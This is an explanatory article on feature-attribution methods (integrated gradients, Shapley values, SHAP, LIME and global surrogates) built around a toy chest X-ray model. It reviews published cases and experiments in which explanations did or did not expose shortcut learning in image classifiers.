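Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, wanted to avoid the problem of flat curves. Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input $x$ with a reference input $x'$, which they call a baseline, and follows the straight line between them. It averages the gradient for each feature along the line, then multiplies the average by the amount the feature has changed:

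$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the X-ray model, take the clear, untagged image (0,0) as the reference. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the image with both features, $L$ and $T$ both equal $\alpha$. The attributions are

$$\mathrm{IG}_L = \int_0^1 (0.3 + 0.1\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.35, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_T = \int_0^1 (0.4 + 0.1\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.45$$

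The attributions add up to 0.8, the difference between the image's output of 0.9 and the reference's output of 0.1. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and proved that integrated gradients has it whenever the function is smooth enough. Because a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, they advise developers to check that the total is approximately right. The method also handles the levelling curve, attributing the full 0.99 to the tag.

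Integrated gradients therefore divides the difference between two outputs among the features. The attributions also depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs, because most of the points on the line are faded images that no scanner would produce. If the last term of the X-ray formula were $0.1L^2T$ instead of $0.1LT$, the output would stay the same for all four possible images, since $L^2 = L$ when $L$ is 0 or 1. But the attributions would become about 0.37 for the opacity and 0.43 for the tag, because the two formulas give different outputs for faded images.

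The reference represents the absence of features, but it is often unclear what absence means for an image. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examines this problem in detail. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black image for object recognition because it contains no objects and usually gets a score near zero. But black is informative on an X-ray, where a collapsed lung leaves a dark region in place of the fine markings radiologists expect. With a black reference, $x_i - x_i'$ is close to zero for every pixel in that region, so the attribution is usually close to zero too, even if the network depends heavily on the darkness. Sarpong and Commey advise against a black reference for images and prefer a blurred or average one, though each of these also requires a choice about what counts as missing.

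### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. Applied to a model, the participants are the features. The calculation starts from a reference and adds the features of the actual input one at a time, recording how much each addition changes the output. The change may depend on the order, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average over all orders. For $d$ features,

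$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all the features, $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before feature $i$.

The X-ray model has only two orders. Starting from (0,0), adding the opacity first raises the output from 0.1 to 0.4, and adding the tag then raises it to 0.9. If the tag comes first, it raises the output from 0.1 to 0.5, and the opacity adds the remaining 0.4:

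$$\phi_L = \frac{0.3 + 0.4}{2} = 0.35, \qquad \phi_T = \frac{0.5 + 0.4}{2} = 0.45$$

These match the integrated gradients for this model and reference, but the two methods can disagree sharply. If the output is the smaller of two numbers, the reference is (0,0) and the input is (1,3), integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the line from the reference to the input. Shapley values split the output equally between the two numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

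Shapley's rule is the only one with four attractive properties: the values add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal values, a feature that never makes a difference gets zero, and the values for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their values. But this uniqueness holds only after someone has decided how to define $v(S)$ when features are missing.

It is also easy to misread a Shapley value as the effect of removing a feature. Removing the tag from the X-ray lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.4, a drop of 0.5. Its Shapley value is 0.45 because the method splits the interaction of 0.1 equally between the two features. A model with no interaction,

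$$f = 0.1 + 0.35L + 0.45T$$

would have exactly the same Shapley values for this image, but removing the tag would lower its output by 0.45. The values therefore can't show whether the model combines the features or simply adds them up. Sundararajan and colleagues concede a similar limit, saying that they have not addressed interactions or the logic the network employs.

Another mistake is to treat an attribution as evidence of what causes the disease. The tag's value of 0.45 describes how the model's output varies, and nobody would conclude from it that tags cause pneumonia. But people often draw causal conclusions about features that look medically plausible, and Sarpong and Commey point out that no standard attribution method supports such conclusions without strong further assumptions.

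### How the reference affects the choice of test

Suppose an investigator sees attribution values of 0.45 for the tag and 0.35 for the opacity. A tag in the corner of the scan should not count for more than an opacity in the lung, so the investigator covers the tag on some scans and pastes it onto others. Covering it lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.4. Pasting it onto a clear scan raises the output from 0.1 to 0.5, which is enough for a positive result. The investigator has found that the model uses the tag as a shortcut.

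Another investigator, working on the same model and the same image, decides to compare the image with a healthy scan from the same machine. This is a sensible choice, since it avoids comparing different kinds of equipment, but the machine prints a tag on every scan. The reference is now (0,1), with an output of 0.5. Adding the opacity raises the output by 0.4, whatever the order. "Adding" the tag changes nothing, because it is already there:

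$$\phi_L = 0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4, \qquad \phi_T = 0$$

The model appears to this investigator to rely on the lung alone, so the investigator has no reason to test the tag. Integrated gradients would give the same misleading impression, because the tag doesn't change along the line from the baseline to the input and so its attribution is zero.

Both sets of values are correct. The first explains why the scan scores higher than a clear scan without a tag, and the second explains why it scores higher than a clear scan with one. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreements like this reflect the analysts' choices and not the model. But the second investigator would have to suspect the tag already to choose a reference without it. Trying several references would help, as long as at least one lacks the tag. The gradient saliency map uses no reference and would have marked the tag in either case.

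### SHAP and its background data

SHAP is the most widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values of a model's features. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and showed that several earlier methods, including LIME, explain an output as a sum of contributions from the features that are present.

In practice SHAP software often fills in missing features from a collection of examples called the background data. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) contains a proof that averaging the values for single references gives the values for the whole background. The investigators' two references can therefore simply be mixed. If every background scan has a clear lung and a share $q$ of them have a tag, the tag's value is $0.45(1-q)$ and the opacity's is $0.35 + 0.05q$:

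| Background scans with a tag | Average background output | Value for the opacity | Value for the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.350 | 0.450 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.355 | 0.405 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.225 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 0.395 | 0.045 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.000 |

A hospital that prints tags on nine out of ten scans and takes the background from its own archive would therefore see hardly any sign of the shortcut, even though the tag raises nearly every patient's score.

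*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes Shapley values as explaining why a model produced a given output instead of the average output. This comparison is harder to interpret because there may be no actual case with the average output. For example, when half the background scans have tags, the average is 0.3, an output the X-ray model never produces.

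Lending provides a real example of the same effect. In *Do not explain without context* (2021), an applicant who had defaulted on a loan gets three different SHAP explanations, depending on whether they are compared with all applicants, only those who defaulted or only those who repaid. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) concludes that users should choose the background to fit the comparison they care about. Software sometimes replaces the background with a few typical cases to save time, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) warns that this can change the quantity being estimated as well as make the estimate less precise.

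When features are correlated, attributions also depend on whether missing features are filled in independently of the known ones. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the model's expected output given the known features, but simplified the calculation by assuming that the features are independent. Suppose half the scans have both an opacity and a tag, the other half have neither, and a second model, $f = 0.1 + 0.8T$, ignores the lung. Its average output is 0.5. Learning that a scan has an opacity raises the expected output to 0.9, because such scans always have a tag. The original definition therefore gives the opacity a value of 0.2, the same as the tag's. Under the independence assumption, the tag gets 0.4 and the opacity gets zero.

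Someone looking for shortcuts usually wants the second answer, because it shows which features the model uses in its calculation. Sarpong and Commey also consider it the natural choice for debugging. But the software has to run the model on combinations of features that never occur in the data, such as a tag on a clear scan, and the resulting outputs may reveal little about how the model behaves on real patients.

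Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, since $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets, or more than a million for twenty features. TreeSHAP avoids this for models built from decision trees by exploiting their structure. Kernel SHAP works with any model by sampling subsets and fitting a weighted sum to the outputs. The weight for a subset of $m$ features is

$$\pi(m) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{m}\,m\,(d-m)}$$

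With ten features, a subset containing only one of them gets 70 times the weight of a subset containing five. Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit with these weights yields exactly the Shapley values if it uses every subset. If it uses only a sample of subsets, the values are estimates and can vary from run to run. Sarpong and Commey therefore want published studies to report the sample size and random seed, along with the reference and the treatment of missing features.

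### LIME's local surrogate

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to work without access to a model's gradients or internal structure. For an image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Software divides the image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels.
2. It makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of the patches greyed out, and runs the model on every copy.
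3. It gives each copy a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original image.
4. It fits a weighted sum of the patches to the model's outputs, using at most $K$ patches.

The explanation is the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the list of patches it retains, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The penalty $\Omega$ is infinite for any model that uses more than $K$ patches. Finding the best $K$ patches exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them by an approximate method before calculating their weights.

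The X-ray has only four versions, so a simplified LIME can use each of them once. Suppose greying out a feature cuts a copy's weight to a quarter. The unaltered image then has a weight of 1, the two copies with one feature have a weight of 1/4 each, and the copy with neither has a weight of 1/16. The best-fitting sum is

$$g = 0.036 + 0.38L + 0.48T$$

A very small neighbourhood would give values close to 0.4 and 0.5, the effects of removing each feature alone. A very large one would give values close to 0.35 and 0.45, the Shapley values for the reference (0,0). The user chooses the neighbourhood's size, and no fact about the model makes one size correct. The surrogate differs from the model even at the image itself, where it predicts 0.896 instead of 0.9. Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME for allowing such mismatches.

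The limit on patches can matter more. With $K = 1$, the explanation contains only the tag, although removing the opacity would lower the output by 0.4. Ribeiro and colleagues set $K$ at 10 when explaining a photograph, so a shortcut ranked eleventh would not have appeared. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what the model does, and each simplification can reduce it. According to Schuster and Boge, however, a complete description of a network would be the most faithful explanation but far too complex for anyone to grasp.

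LIME identifies a few parts of one image that best predict how the model responds when software hides parts of that image. It covers only features present in the image, so its explanation of an untagged scan cannot include tags, however much adding one would raise the score. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that one case reveals little about a whole model, so they added a procedure for selecting a varied set of cases to explain. They also acknowledge that patches can't express everything a model might use. For example, no single patch explains why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The same problem would arise if a chest X-ray model responded to the overall exposure of the image, and a tester who looked only at patches might never think to vary it.

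### Global surrogates

A global surrogate imitates the model across all its inputs. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) describes the usual recipe for a decision tree, a flow chart of yes/no questions. The analyst takes a set of inputs $X$, runs the complex model $g$ on them, and trains a tree $h$ on the model's outputs instead of the true answers, so that

$$h(X) \approx g(X)$$

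Analysts then assume that features near the top of the tree, or that appear in it often, are important to the model. Fidelity measures the tree's success by how closely its outputs match the model's. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) makes clear that fidelity compares the tree with the model, not with the original data. A tree can therefore have perfect fidelity while reproducing all of a bad model's mistakes.

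A tree with four endpoints, one for each possible image, would copy the X-ray model exactly. This is rarely possible for larger models, since a tree that separated every combination of twenty yes/no features would need more than a million endpoints. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that any model made of many decision trees can be converted into a single tree that behaves identically. Even checking whether a given tree matches such a model is NP-hard, though, so no known method is fast in every case. Analysts usually settle for measuring fidelity on a finite set of inputs.

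High fidelity on such a set can hide a shortcut. Suppose again that half the available scans have both an opacity and a tag, and the rest have neither. The model outputs 0.9 for the first half and 0.1 for the second. A tree that splits only on opacity reproduces every output, but so does a tree that splits only on the tag, and the data don't favour either. An analyst who happened to get the first tree would see a sensible rule with 100% fidelity. But for a scan with a tag and no opacity, that tree would output 0.1 and the model 0.5.

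Running the model on more varied inputs would reveal the mismatch. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) presents a method that actively samples inputs while building the tree, and its trees matched the original models better than trees from a standard method. In the X-ray example, this would help only if the new inputs included images with only the opacity or only the tag.

A global surrogate thus provides a short set of rules that gives roughly the same outputs as the model on certain inputs, but it doesn't show that the model reaches its outputs by those rules. Some researchers try to address this by comparing feature attributions for the surrogate with those for the model, which *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) calls internal fidelity. With the reference (0,0), the tree that splits on opacity has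 Shapley values of 0.8 for the opacity and zero for the tag, while the model has 0.35 and 0.45, so the comparison would alert the analyst to the tag. With a tagged reference, the tag's value would be zero for both the tree and the model.

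## When have explanations led investigators to a revealing test?

Some real models have turned out to depend on marks much like the scanner tag in the toy X-ray model, and explanations have sometimes helped investigators find these marks. In some cases, a heat map was their only reason to run a test. The explanation deserves less credit in other cases, where investigators already knew from ordinary testing that something was wrong or could have chosen the same test without the map.

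### A horse classifier and its source tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers on twenty kinds of object. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on it. One was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that turns an image's local edges and textures into a long list of numbers and takes a weighted sum. The two did almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of horses above other pictures, was 81.60% for the deep network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

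Lapuschkin and colleagues then made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method passes the output score backwards through the model, dividing it at each layer by each unit's contribution, until every pixel has a share. The deep network's maps were bright on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps were brightest in the lower left corner, where some of the photographs had a copyright tag. The researchers went back to the collection and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures.

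They confirmed the fault by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. This evidence comes from changing one thing and comparing the outputs, so it doesn't depend on the accuracy of the heat maps.

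Lapuschkin and colleagues admit that a very attentive person could have noticed the tags, but apparently nobody did in almost a decade. The scores also contained a hint, because the Fisher vector classifier trailed the deep network by between 13 and 35 points on birds, cats, cows, dogs and sheep, but by only about one point on horses. That might have puzzled someone, although many of the horse pictures came from riding competitions, where hurdles also indicate a horse. Even a puzzled tester would have had no particular reason to try the corner of the image, so the heat maps deserve most of the credit.

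Reading heat maps one at a time is slow, so the researchers also automated the work with a procedure called spectral relevance analysis. It shrinks the maps to a common size, links each map to the ones most similar to it, and uses the links to sort the maps into clusters. The horse maps formed four clusters: one for horses with riders, one for hurdles and similar scenery, one for tags on upright pictures, and one for tags on wide pictures. The researchers already knew about the tag, so this was mainly a check on the procedure.

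Clustering the heat maps revealed a new problem with how the deep network classified aeroplanes. The network accepted only square images, so software had padded oblong photographs by repeating the pixels at their borders. In aeroplane pictures this usually added a plain strip of blue sky, and one cluster of heat maps was bright on that strip. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. An engineer might have varied the padding anyway as a routine precaution, but the researchers had missed the problem when they looked through heat maps for all twenty classes by hand.

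In a third example, a network played the video game Pinball better than people do. Its heat maps did not highlight the flippers, so the researchers watched the games in which this happened. The network was nudging the table to pass the ball over a scoring switch repeatedly, without nudging hard enough to incur a penalty. Someone could have worked this out without the heat maps by watching enough games, though the researchers think it would have taken far longer.

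### Pneumonia at three hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and an Indiana hospital network. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but only 1.2% of the NIH X-rays and 1.0% of the Indiana ones.

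A network trained on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an area under the curve of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It also scored much lower on each hospital separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The combined score was higher because the network could improve it by telling the two hospitals apart.

The size of this bonus follows from the disease rates, since the area under the curve depends only on how often an X-ray with pneumonia outscores one without it. In the pooled data, about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and simply ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. It gets a pair right when the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, which happens about 73% of the time.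 In about 25% of pairs both X-rays come from the same hospital, and such ties count as half:

$$0.73 + \frac{0.25}{2} \approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues tried such a program and measured 0.861.

The researchers suspected that their network was doing something similar, so they trained another network to name the hospital. It was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. They made heat maps only for this second network, and the maps were especially bright in the corners, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side. But when the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Covering the tokens would therefore not have removed the shortcut.

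In the most revealing experiment, Zech and colleagues varied the pneumonia rate at each hospital while keeping the overall rate at 5%. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Score at the same two hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
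| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its training data. When they were unequal, its score rose at those hospitals and fell in Indiana. The overall pattern is clear, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

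The differences in disease rates were enough to suggest this experiment without a heat map, and the maps came from a network that did not diagnose pneumonia. Zech and colleagues describe heat maps as an inexact way to find out what drives a prediction. They learned some of the most useful facts by looking at the X-rays. For instance, a network could distinguish Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards with 100% accuracy, and the researchers later noticed that the emergency department's machines stored images with black and white reversed.

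### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Scientists built thousands of AI systems in 2020 to detect COVID-19 in X-rays and other chest scans. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated what such systems had learned. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes their method. Some researchers already suspected that the systems were responding to arrows and other irrelevant marks. Developers had mostly published instructions for building their models rather than the models themselves, so DeGrave and colleagues built a typical model and varied its design and training to produce hundreds of versions.

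DeGrave and colleagues first tested the models on X-rays from new sources, and performance fell. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found that models were accurate on X-rays from sources they had trained on and performed poorly on others. External testing had therefore established that the models were unreliable before DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps to investigate why.

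Some of the maps were bright over the lungs, but others were bright over text, arrows or the corners of the image. DeGrave and colleagues followed up by using generative networks to make X-rays of people without COVID-19 resemble those of people with it, and vice versa. The original models usually misclassified the altered images. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that the models used the features the networks had changed. Strictly, the result shows only that the models used some of those features, since a generated image can differ from the original in many ways at once.

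In a simpler experiment, the researchers took pairs of X-rays, one positive and one negative, and swapped the written markers between them. The models' performance depended on the markers. Saliency maps had pointed to text as a likely influence, but a radiologist could have suggested it too, and Zech and colleagues had warned about corner markers three years earlier.

Other investigators found problems in COVID-19 models without using explanations to choose their tests. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers covered the lungs in chest X-rays and some models detected COVID-19 as well as before. It also cites a study that identified Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of recorded interviews. To choose these tests, a researcher only has to know which part of the input should matter. Hiding that part checks for every shortcut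 elsewhere at once, but it doesn't identify which one the model uses. It can also miss a shortcut inside the hidden part, such as the chest tubes doctors use to treat a collapsed lung.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one suspected difference between positive and negative X-rays. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A saliency map would probably have been little help, because sharpness and contrast can be properties of the whole image.

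### Models trained without labels

Many developers now train a small classifier on top of a general-purpose model that has learned from images without task-specific labels. A fault in the general-purpose model can therefore spread to many classifiers. Researchers call such faults Clever Hans effects, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) built a COVID-19 classifier using PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. They used two collections of X-rays. An older NIH collection supplied only negative cases, and a newer collection hosted on GitHub supplied all the positive cases and some negative ones. The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over the positive and negative cases. It labelled every NIH image correctly, but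 wrongly labelled 40% of the negative GitHub images as positive (10 of only 25 in the test set).

To find the cause, the researchers used a version of LRP that shows which parts of two images lead a model to represent them as similar. For pairs of COVID-19 cases, these parts were often written annotations. Kauffmann and colleagues stress that this method doesn't require knowing which collection an image came from, whereas comparing error rates does. That could be useful when records are missing, but a developer who has just merged two collections knows the source of each image, so comparing error rates by source is an obvious check.

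The researchers then tested CLIP, the general model on which PubMedCLIP is based, on photographs of trucks. Explanations suggested that CLIP grouped garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. Adding a logo to every test picture lowered CLIP's accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%, while the accuracy of a comparable model trained with labels fell only from 83.8% to 83.2%. After the researchers removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, adding the logo made almost no difference. These results confirm the fault, but the suspicion wasn't new, because earlier work had already found that models used logos to recognise garbage trucks.

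The explanation plays a larger role in their industrial example. Factories use anomaly detectors to find defective products, and *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported flawed strategies in every detector it examined. Kauffmann and colleagues looked at a simple detector that scores a product by how much its picture differs from pictures of flawless ones. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed defects and false alarms, was surprisingly high at 0.92 out of 1. Heat maps were brightest on the real defects but also gave some weight to the empty background. The researchers then divided the explanation by level of detail as well as by location, and found that most of this background weight came from very fine detail.

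This suggested that the detector might fail if something smoothed the images. The researchers therefore switched to a better program for shrinking the images, one that smooths them slightly. The F1 score fell to 0.80, and the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the image quality improved. With less fine detail, every product looked closer to the flawless ones, so more defective products passed. Blurring the images before the detector received them almost eliminated the problem.

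An engineer could have tried different resizing software without the explanation, but there are many harmless-looking changes to try, and the explanation gave a reason to start with this one. However, an ordinary heat map would not have separated fine detail from coarse, so the researchers had to suspect that the level of detail mattered before the explanation could show it.

### Brain scans and skin photographs

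Software often removes the skull from a brain scan before a network receives it, a step called skull-stripping. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, suspected from earlier research that this step affects what a network learns. They used 990 scans from people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from healthy people of similar age and sex. Networks were right about 71% of the time when trained on complete scans and about 82% of the time when trained on skull-stripped scans. LRP maps for the networks trained on skull-stripped scans were bright mainly along the outer edge of the brain, where the software had cut.

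The researchers then trained new networks on scans turned into pure black and white, which removed the texture of the brain tissue but kept its shape. On scans with the skull removed, these networks were still right between 78% and 82% of the time, so the brain's shape is enough for nearly the same accuracy. This does not quite show what the *original* networks used, since a network trained without texture has to learn from something else. Changing the cut edge on the original networks' inputs would have been a more direct test.

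It is also debatable whether this is a shortcut. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors already use brain volume as a sign of it. A heat map that highlights the edge could mean that a network measures this shrinkage or that it responds to a quirk of the cutting software. Only a network that responds to the quirk would be likely to fail when a hospital changes that software. Tinauer and colleagues recommend routinely testing how sensitive a model is to such processing steps, which doesn't require a heat map.

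DeGrave and Lee also helped audit programs that judge whether a photograph shows skin cancer. *More than skin deep* (2024), from the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science, describes a method based on features that dermatologists consider clinically important. The researchers combined it with generative AI and applied it to five classifiers from universities and companies, according to Stanford HAI, an AI institute. The UW Medical Scientist Training Program's *New Paper in Nature Biomedical Engineering* (2024) reports that the classifiers used some features that dermatologists trust, such as patterns of pigmentation, and some that were medically irrelevant. A tester can vary a named feature, whereas an ordinary heat map would only mark a patch of skin.

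### Huskies, wolves and a planted fault

The most famous example of an explanation exposing a shortcut comes from an experiment on people. To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves. They chose twenty training pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow.

Researchers showed 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning ten predictions from a classifier that told wolves from huskies. It got two wrong, labeling a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Ten students said they trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations, which marked the snowy background. Afterward, three students trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow.

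This is good evidence that an explanation can help people notice a simple, visible fault. But no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so some of the improvement might have come from the extra look. Nearly half of the students had thought of snow without any explanation. Since Ribeiro and colleagues had planted the fault, the experiment also can't show that LIME finds faults its users didn't expect.

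### What the successes leave out

The table compares the cases in which investigators found a fault they had not planted.

| Fault | What first raised suspicion | What the explanation added | Most informative test | Could testers have chosen it without the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag on horse pictures | The heat maps | The corner of the image | Removing and adding the tag | Unlikely |
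| Padding on aeroplane pictures | The clustered heat maps | The strip at the border | Changing the padding | Yes, as a routine check |
| Hospital differences in pneumonia X-rays | Disease rates and results elsewhere | Evidence that most of the image identified the hospital | Varying the disease rates in training | Yes |
| Text on COVID-19 X-rays | Doubts about irrelevant marks and poor results on new data | Text, arrows and corners as suspects | Swapping the text | Yes |
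| Logos on trucks | Earlier research on logos | Evidence that CLIP used them too | Adding a logo to every picture | Yes |
| Fine detail in factory pictures | A surprisingly good score | The level of detail involved | Changing the resizing software | Possibly |
| Brain outline in MRI scans | Earlier research on processing | The edge of the brain | Training without texture | Yes |

The last column is partly a matter of judgment, and hindsight probably makes it understate how much the explanations helped. Swapping the text on two X-rays looks like an obvious test once someone has done it, but a tester with fifty equally obvious ideas might not have tried it for months. But in the two cases with the most direct consequences for patients, pneumonia and COVID-19, tests on data from elsewhere revealed the failure, and the explanations then helped investigators understand it.

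In every case, the researchers also needed an experiment to test what the explanation suggested about the model or its training data. For example, a bright corner in a heat map gave them a reason to edit that corner of the image, but the evidence about the model's behaviour came from how the edit affected its output.

These cases cannot show how often explanations work, because researchers are much more likely to publish a success. A team that sees nothing odd in its heat maps and releases a faulty model usually doesn't publish a paper about it, and neither does a team that edits a suspicious bright spot and finds that the model's output stays the same. Eight published discoveries could therefore come from ten teams with faulty models or from a thousand. The overlooked aeroplane padding is a rare published case of people examining explanations and missing a fault, and it was reported only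 because a later analysis of the same kind of heat map found the fault.

The successes are also not fully independent, because several of Lapuschkin's co-authors had helped to invent LRP, and three of them also worked on Kauffmann's study. Researchers tend to demonstrate a method on examples where it works well, so these examples are likely to be more favourable than what an ordinary hospital or factory would get from the same tools. This is no reason to doubt the results with the edited horse pictures or the missed factory defects, which anyone can check by repeating the experiments. To estimate the success rate, researchers would need to plant known faults in some models, leave others sound, and count the misses and false alarms as well as the discoveries.

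## How often do explanations reveal a fault that nobody suspected?

Researchers have also planted faults in models and measured how well explanations exposed them. They ran the main experiments between 2020 and 2023, mostly on explanation methods that are still in common use. Explanations worked fairly well when readers knew what to look for, but much worse when they didn't suspect the fault.

### Planting the faults

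Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When given the backgrounds alone, the network still produced the matching label 97% of the time. The researchers then applied 15 attribution methods, including gradients, LIME and a version of SHAP, and the methods attributed importance to the background.

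The methods were less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers flipped the labels on 10% of the training pictures and compared each mislabelled picture's heat map with one from a network trained on the correct label. The pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99 on a scale of visual similarity where 1 means identical. Someone looking through the maps would have had little chance of noticing which labels were wrong.

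Unlike the researchers in the background experiment, a person inspecting a model may not know where to look for a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used three sets of images: hand X-rays, which a model sorts into five age groups; X-rays of arthritic knees; and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each set, they marked the training images of a single class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, every hand X-ray from the pre-puberty group might carry the letters "MGH".

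To test whether each model had learned the fault, the researchers took images that it placed in other classes, added the mark, and counted how many it then placed in the marked class. They called a model faulty if more than 85% switched, and sound if fewer than 10% did for every class and all three marks. This test requires no explanation method.

### Known and unknown faults

The 2022 experiment covered four attribution methods. Besides plain gradients and integrated gradients, these were SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network. The researchers compared heat maps using the same scale of visual similarity, on which they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The results for the tag on hand X-rays were as follows:

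| Maps compared | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on a tagged image, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and sound models on an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Faulty and sound models on a tagged image | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sound model on a tagged image, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

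The faulty model's maps highlighted the tag (first row), but the sound model's maps highlighted it almost as well (last row), even though that model did not use it. Plain gradients did even worse on the dog photographs, where the sound model's maps resembled the ideal map slightly more (0.76) than the faulty model's did (0.71). A reviewer who saw a bright tag would have had no good reason to judge one model faulty and the other sound.

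For the blurred background, the similarity between the faulty model's maps and the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three datasets, so knowing about the blur in advance would not have helped much.

The second row represents a reviewer who doesn't know about the tag and happens to see only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps would not alert this reviewer. Their figures support this less clearly than their other conclusions, since three of the four methods gave maps that were only weakly similar. Whether that difference could serve as a warning depends on how much the maps of two sound models differ.

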